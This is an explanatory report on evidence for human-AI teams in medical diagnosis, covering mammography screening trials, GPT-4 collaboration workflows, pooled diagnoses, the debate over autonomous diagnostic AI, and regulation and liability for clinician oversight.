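*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after a Danish programme began using AI routinely, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, readings fell by 33.5% and recalls fell by about 20%. The review attributes these results to the national programme, but de Vries and colleagues describe them as coming from routine use in one region, around Copenhagen. The figures compare the periods before and after AI was introduced, so new staff, new equipment or a different mix of women could explain part of the difference.

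ScienceBlog reports that several Swedish and Danish programmes have adopted AI, largely because they are short of radiologists, and that randomized trials are under way in Norway, Australia and Britain.

### What these comparisons can show

MASAI, PRAIM and the Spanish trial all compare a human-AI team with two radiologists. They can therefore show augmentation, and the standard is demanding because the "human alone" is already a pair of experts. They can't show synergy, because none of them reports how the AI would have done by itself. In MASAI, the AI never analysed the control group's mammograms. In PRAIM, it gave no verdict on about 39% of examinations, so there is no complete set of AI decisions.

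MASAI did not test the AI alone. That matters more for understanding human-AI teams than for a programme deciding whether to adopt the AI, because the programme's alternative is its current radiologists. The AI alone might have found as many cancers as the team did, with more or fewer false alarms, and the trial's results would have been the same.

Because MASAI was randomized, it is the best evidence on whether the whole package works, but it can't show which part is responsible. The radiologists saw scores and marks, read high-scoring cases twice and were told to recall patients with the highest scores. Any of these could account for most of the extra cancers detected. The same radiologists also read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which one. If using the AI made them less careful without it, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy clinics, the trial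 would exaggerate the benefit.

ScreenTrustCAD and the Spanish trial applied every method to the same women, which removes differences between patients and makes small gains easier to detect. But doctors treat a cancer as soon as any method finds it, so nobody can observe whether it would have become an interval cancer under a method that missed it. These trials therefore can't repeat MASAI's most important test.

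### Why a human reader may still be worth having

When the AI only sorts, its mistakes are easier to correct. A radiologist still reads the images of women with low scores, so a cancer among them may still be found, whereas an AI filter would clear those women without a reading. Technical faults also do less harm when the AI only sorts. In MASAI, software failures left 342 women without an AI analysis, and they received standard reading. In Aberdeen, an old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and radiologists read them as usual. If the AI's scores drift downwards, too many women in a sorting programme get one reader instead of two, but with a filter they get none.

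Radiologists' readings also provide the records needed to check the AI. We know about the 20 cancers that AI tagged as normal in Germany and the 11 it cleared in Spain only because radiologists read those cases.

The protection is limited, though, because radiologists expect to find little in these cases. In PRAIM, they read half of the examinations tagged normal in 16 seconds or less. The protection is also expensive. At the earlier illustrative prices of $10 for a reading and $1,000 for a false alarm, double reading of the tagged examinations cost about $250,000 for each cancer found in PRAIM's AI group and $130,000 in its control group. If a missed cancer costs $100,000, as before, the German programme would do better to let the AI clear the tagged examinations.

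The Spanish figures lead to the opposite conclusion. Reading the cleared examinations there cost about $36,000 for each of the 11 cancers, excluding the cost of false alarms. The total would exceed $100,000 per cancer only if radiologists had raised false alarms for more than 3.5% of these low-risk women, which is unlikely given that the rate for all women was 4.2%. For ordinary mammography alone, however, the readings cost about $108,000 per cancer, so the answer depends on which machine took the images, even within this trial.

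## Should the team be redesigned, or the clinician taken out of some diagnoses?

For diagnosis in general, the evidence for redesigning the team is better than the evidence for removing the clinician. Teams seem to do better when the doctor and the AI reach their answers separately, or do different jobs, than when the doctor simply looks at the AI's answer. For a few narrow tasks, such as clearing low-risk mammograms, leaving the clinician out may already make sense. The evidence for letting AI diagnose patients by itself more broadly comes mostly from written or simulated cases.

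### A structured second opinion

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors using GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to close that gap in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* by changing how doctors and GPT-4 work together. They tested seventy American physicians with the earlier cases and scoring scheme, but gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a doctor.

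In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses and suggested next steps before the doctor answered. In the other, the doctor answered first using conventional resources, then gave the AI the case and those answers, and could revise them after reading its analysis. In both groups, the AI could set its diagnoses beside the doctor's, show where they differed and criticize each one, and the doctor could then question the AI.

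| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both arrangements achieved augmentation but not synergy. The assisted doctors' scores did not differ significantly from the AI's, but the AI's average comes from only 30 answers, so the trial can't establish that they were equal. (The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which matches the median rather than the average.)

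The doctors gained 7 to 10 points, compared with about 2 in the earlier trial. The new instructions may explain the larger gain, but the trials also differed in other ways. Everyone pasted the full case into the system, so the AI did not rely on a doctor's partial summary. Only 8% of the participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The 75% baseline also comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's analysis, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case twice.

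The order made little difference to the overall score, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among the doctors who answered first, the AI's analysis improved this part of the score in 52 cases and worsened it in 12.

Neither arrangement kept both judgements independent. In one group, doctors read the AI's answer before forming their own, and in the other, the AI received the doctor's answer before giving its own. Everett and colleagues told the AI to ignore the doctor's answers, but it did not always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% when it had not. A doctor could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation. The software could prevent this by saving the AI's answer before it receives the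 doctor's, and showing neither answer until both are complete.

### Pooling separate answers

Pooling goes further by combining the answers with a formula, so nobody has to decide whom to trust. A 2025 experiment by Zöller and colleagues used more than 2,000 written cases and 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* reports that the researchers had five language models diagnose the same cases and then simulated different combinations. Groups that mixed physicians and models outperformed individual physicians, individual models, physician-only groups and model-only groups. Even pairing one physician with one model produced synergy, meaning that the pair did better than either alone.

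A simple way to pool ranked lists is to give each diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. Suppose a patient has chest pain and three partners produce these lists:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Pneumonia | Pulmonary embolism | Heart failure |
| Model A | Pulmonary embolism | Pericarditis | Aortic dissection |
| Model B | Heart attack | Pulmonary embolism | Pneumonia |

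Pulmonary embolism gets 2 points, pneumonia 1.33 and heart attack 1. The pooled answer is pulmonary embolism, although only one partner put it first.

This works because there is usually one right diagnosis but many possible wrong ones, so partners who work independently tend to make different mistakes. Suppose five partners each name the right diagnosis half the time, independently, and no two ever make the same mistake. Their most common answer, with ties broken at random, would be right 84% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, the same five partners would gain nothing by voting, because all the wrong votes would go to the same answer.

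The benefit disappears if the partners copy each other. If four of the five always gave the same answer, they would win every vote and the group would be right only 50% of the time. Adding models therefore helps less if they make similar mistakes, and a physician who has read a model's answer adds less than one who hasn't.

A 2025 study in The Lancet Digital Health suggests that pooling also protects models from one doctor's bad guess. It tested five models on 35 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. The models named the right diagnosis more often when they received the combined suggestions of several resident physicians. A single physician's suggestions sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. This fits the finding by Lopez and colleagues that a clinician's wrong hunch can mislead a model.

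These results are promising, but a hospital would have to pay several people to diagnose each patient, or rely on one physician and accept a smaller gain. The simulation also ended with the pooled answer. In a clinic, a doctor would probably see that answer and could reject it, so the doctor would again have to decide when to trust advice.

### Giving each partner a different job

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argue in the journal Radiology that radiologists and AI should mostly stop doing the same job on the same case. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three ways to divide the work.

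In the AI-first model, the AI handles an early part of the job, such as summarizing the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images. Some evidence for this comes from the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists became more accurate when they saw the clinical history but not when they saw the AI's prediction. A good summary gives radiologists information that is not in the image, whereas a prediction often repeats what they have already seen. But a summary may omit something important, and a radiologist who relies on it would not know.

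In the doctor-first model, the radiologist reads the images, and the AI then drafts the report or recommends follow-up. The radiologist can check the draft against their own reading. This could save time, but there is less reason to expect better diagnoses.

The case-allocation model gives some cases to the AI, some to a radiologist and some to both. In Rajpurkar and Topol's example, an AI clears normal results and passes the rest on. This is an AI filter, and it has the problems described in earlier sections.

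A hospital could combine these models. For example, a trauma centre might use the AI-first version for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first version when teaching residents. Rajpurkar and Topol present this as an unproven framework to test in pilot programmes. They also want a separate body to certify that a system works in practice, because they think this goes beyond the usual role of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

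### The case for AI alone

In August 2026, the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA) published an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors, including doctors who use AI. They expect it to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) argues that AI is already better than doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. It predicts that AI will keep improving while doctors who depend on it lose skill. It also argues that once AI alone is reliably better at a task, adding a doctor makes the results worse.

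Some of the evidence for the first step is striking. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as physicians, at 19% lower cost per case, though the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a randomized trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

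Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) adds that the essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Emanuel and colleagues also discount a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. The objection is reasonable, but some of their own evidence also comes from outdated systems. If newer models are better, both sets of studies understate AI's current performance.

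The claim that doctors make a superior AI worse is the weakest step in the argument. It relies largely on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which teams did worse on average than the AI alone when the AI was the better partner. But in nearly all of those experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and made the final decision. A few experiments divided the work in advance, and in two of these the team outperformed the AI even though the AI was the better partner. A person can therefore improve on an AI that outperforms them if the work is suitably divided.

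The essay also cites the 16-point gap between GPT-4 alone and doctors using it in the trial by Goh and colleagues. When Everett and colleagues reused those cases with a different workflow, the gap was 2 to 5 points. This evidence is a good reason to stop asking doctors to overrule an AI whose answer they have just read, but it doesn't establish that doctors should have no part in the diagnosis.

Two of the four writers could profit if readers accept their conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to check which studies they chose, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The American Medical Association (AMA), their most prominent critic, also has an interest, because its members' work is at stake.

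### Which objections are about accuracy?

If a large trial found that AI alone made fewer serious errors with real patients than doctors using AI did, some objections would be much weaker, but others would still stand.

The most common complaint is that the evidence comes from artificial cases. According to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), which summarizes an article in Wired, AMA chief executive John Whyte objected that some of the cited studies were only simulations and that some contradicted the essay. Emanuel replied that the essay is a prediction about four years from now, which is a fair defence of a forecast but doesn't justify removing doctors today.

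The physician Vinay Prasad argues that an expert has usually collected, checked and edited the facts before the AI sees them. Robert Wachter, another physician, agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when it receives a curated set of facts, but doubts that patients can supply those facts themselves. He cites the Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, in which people consulting a chatbot did much worse than the chatbot did when given the full case.

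Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer him in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They point out that the Oxford participants were describing somebody else's symptoms. A participant might report "the worst headache of my life" as a bad headache, but they think a real patient would not. They also cite AMIE, a Google system designed to interview patients. Physicians who judged simulated consultations rated its questions about the patient's complaint favourably 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human doctors' questions.

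Only part of the Oxford result applies to autonomous AI. The models were less accurate when talking with participants, which matters for an AI that has to interview patients, though one that asks better questions might recover some of that accuracy. Accuracy fell further when participants left the AI's suggestions out of their final answers, and that drop wouldn't happen if the AI made the diagnosis itself.

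A few tests have involved real patients. Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best example is a study of 461 visits in which an AI questioned patients online and recommended treatment. Its recommendations were better than those of the physicians, who also saw the patients and had access to its advice. This is stronger evidence than a written vignette, although the physicians may not have read the advice. Prasad, who argues the other side, notes that AMIE scored only 56% with 100 real patients, with a physician supervising every conversation. That figure means little without a score for doctors diagnosing the same patients.

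Better recommendations may also fail to make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which an AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. The AI was advising clinicians, so the caution applies to human-AI teams as much as to AI alone.

Physical examination matters partly for accuracy, because an AI that cannot feel an abdomen lacks evidence that a doctor could collect. But a nurse or another clinician could do the examination and enter the findings, so the need for an examination is a reason to keep a person in the room, not to let that person overrule the AI's diagnosis. The JAMA essay accepts that surgery, childbirth and colonoscopy still need human hands.

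Other objections would stand even if AI were more accurate. In an article in Annals of Internal Medicine, Parsons and Rodman argue that only a human can weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk and answer for the outcome. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes this as an argument for human accountability in treatment decisions, and reports that the two physicians acknowledge that AI is getting better at diagnosis. Their position is therefore compatible with leaving some diagnoses to AI, as long as a doctor discusses the result with the patient and they decide together what to do.

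The AMA's position may also leave room for an AI to perform a diagnostic test while a doctor provides the rest of the care. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reports that Whyte insists physicians must stay in the loop but also says that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine. Whyte also doubts that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department.

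Patients' wishes deserve weight, but they may depend on the alternatives. Someone who prefers a doctor might choose differently if the AI were much more accurate or the doctor had a three-month waiting list. Wachter expects patients to keep valuing what doctors offer beyond diagnosing and choosing treatments, and he compares doctors to hotel doormen, whose job involves more than opening the door.

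Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman does not kill anyone, whereas doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. That figure shows how serious the problem is, but not how many of them an AI would have avoided. Still, they are right that keeping a doctor in a diagnosis can harm patients if it leads to more errors. People who defend the doctor's role on other grounds should say how many extra errors they would accept.

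The case for AI alone differs from the case for patients asking a chatbot, though the two are easy to confuse. *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reports that US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country." He may be right about the model, but in the Oxford study people who consulted a chatbot were worse at naming relevant conditions than people using their usual sources.

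### What does the law require?

US federal law has no general rule that a doctor must approve every AI diagnosis. The FDA authorizes medical devices for particular uses, which may or may not include review by a clinician. In 2018 it authorized a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. An AI that clears mammograms without a radiologist reading them would need authorization for that use, even if it were already authorized to assist radiologists.

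Some software doesn't need FDA authorization. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a program that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. The Minnesota Medical Association (2026) warns that no national system governs AI that falls outside the definition of a device.

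This exemption assumes that a professional who can check the reasoning will do so well enough to protect patients. The experiments with explanations and sources give reason to doubt this. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, for example, doctors often abandoned a right answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Hospitals that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

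The Act doesn't explicitly require a doctor to approve every diagnosis, and the oversight it requires depends on the system's risks and how autonomous it is. An AI filter might comply if staff monitored its results and could switch it off, but it is not yet clear what oversight regulators will accept as effective. Other European and national health laws may require a doctor's involvement.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as triage of emergency patients. For AI in products that need safety approval under other EU laws, such as most diagnostic software, they apply from August 2, 2028. EU rules on medical devices already apply.

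### Who is to blame for an override?

Liability can discourage doctors from correcting an AI even when the law allows them to. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's output may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but a doctor who rejects it has to document and justify the decision, and may be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

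A doctor who dismisses an AI's warning takes a visible personal risk that ordering another test usually doesn't carry. Some doctors may therefore follow every AI warning but still act on their own suspicions when the AI finds nothing.

Suppose a doctor and an AI each correctly clear 90% of healthy patients, and their errors are independent. If a warning from either one leads to further tests, the team clears only 81%, so its false alarm rate is 19%, compared with 10% for either partner alone. The team will also find more disease, and some hospitals may accept that tradeoff, but they should choose it deliberately rather than out of fear of lawsuits.

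In October 2026 the AMA proposed dividing liability among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the proposal also targets indemnification clauses in AI companies' contracts, which determine who pays when a patient makes a claim. Dividing liability makes sense because a doctor can't fix a badly trained model and a developer can't control how much time a hospital allows for each case.

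Doctors are also asking for legal protection from AI's mistakes (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). If that protection applied only when doctors followed the AI, overriding it would become even riskier by comparison. Protecting any reasonable, documented decision, whether or not it agreed with the AI, would remove much of the imbalance.

When an AI works alone, there may be no doctor to hold responsible. The JAMA essay acknowledges that current liability rules assume a supervising human, and that US payment systems have no category for care without a clinician. These gaps could keep doctors signing off on AI decisions long after people stop believing that this improves accuracy.

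### A signature on every case

Toro-Tobon argues that requiring a clinician to approve AI output shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and often can't see how the system reached its answer.

A trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, described in Bihorac's *When you work with intelligent machines* (2026), supports this concern. After a 20-hour course on evaluating AI answers, 44 physicians each worked through six cases with access to AI advice. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. In one, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis by citing a test result that did not exist. These physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those with accurate advice. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. The trial had no untrained group, so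 it could not show whether the course helped, but the course did not make the physicians reliable at catching errors.

Bihorac also cites a 2023 study in which Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 American clinicians. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw systematically biased AI predictions, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to help.

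These experiments included far more AI errors than a good system would make, and rare errors may be even harder to catch. With a good system, a few wrong overrides can also cancel the benefit of the clinician's corrections. If an AI is right on 98% of cases and the clinician corrects 30% of its errors, wrongly changing about 0.6% of its correct answers cancels the gain. As the AI improves, the clinician has to check more correct answers to find each error and has less reason to expect one.

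Review may still be worthwhile if the mistakes it catches are much more serious than the ones it causes. Stopping an AI from sending home a patient with meningitis does more good than several needless tests do harm. A hospital should measure this, for example by slipping known AI errors into the review queue, as researchers have done with cancers in mammography, and counting how many the clinicians catch.

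Approving an AI's answer is also different from reading the images and making the diagnosis, as radiologists did in the MASAI trial. A clinician who approves hundreds of finished reports has less chance to find a cancer that the AI rated as low risk, though both arrangements have a "human in the loop".

Some people on opposite sides of the JAMA dispute agree on an alternative to case-by-case approval. According to Axios' *Future of Health Care*, Alon Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel want autonomous clinical AI to be licensed, much as doctors are. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA also considers assessing generative AI devices in ways similar to those used for physicians. The AMA disagrees, at least about the title, and maintains in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* that AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

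A regulator could license an AI only for the patients and tasks on which it has proved reliable, and withdraw the licence if the AI's performance declined. But an AI can change more suddenly than a doctor's knowledge, because its developer can replace the model overnight, and one faulty update could affect patients at every hospital using the software, not just one doctor's patients. Each important update might therefore need its own test, and hospitals would still have to check the AI on their own machines and patients.
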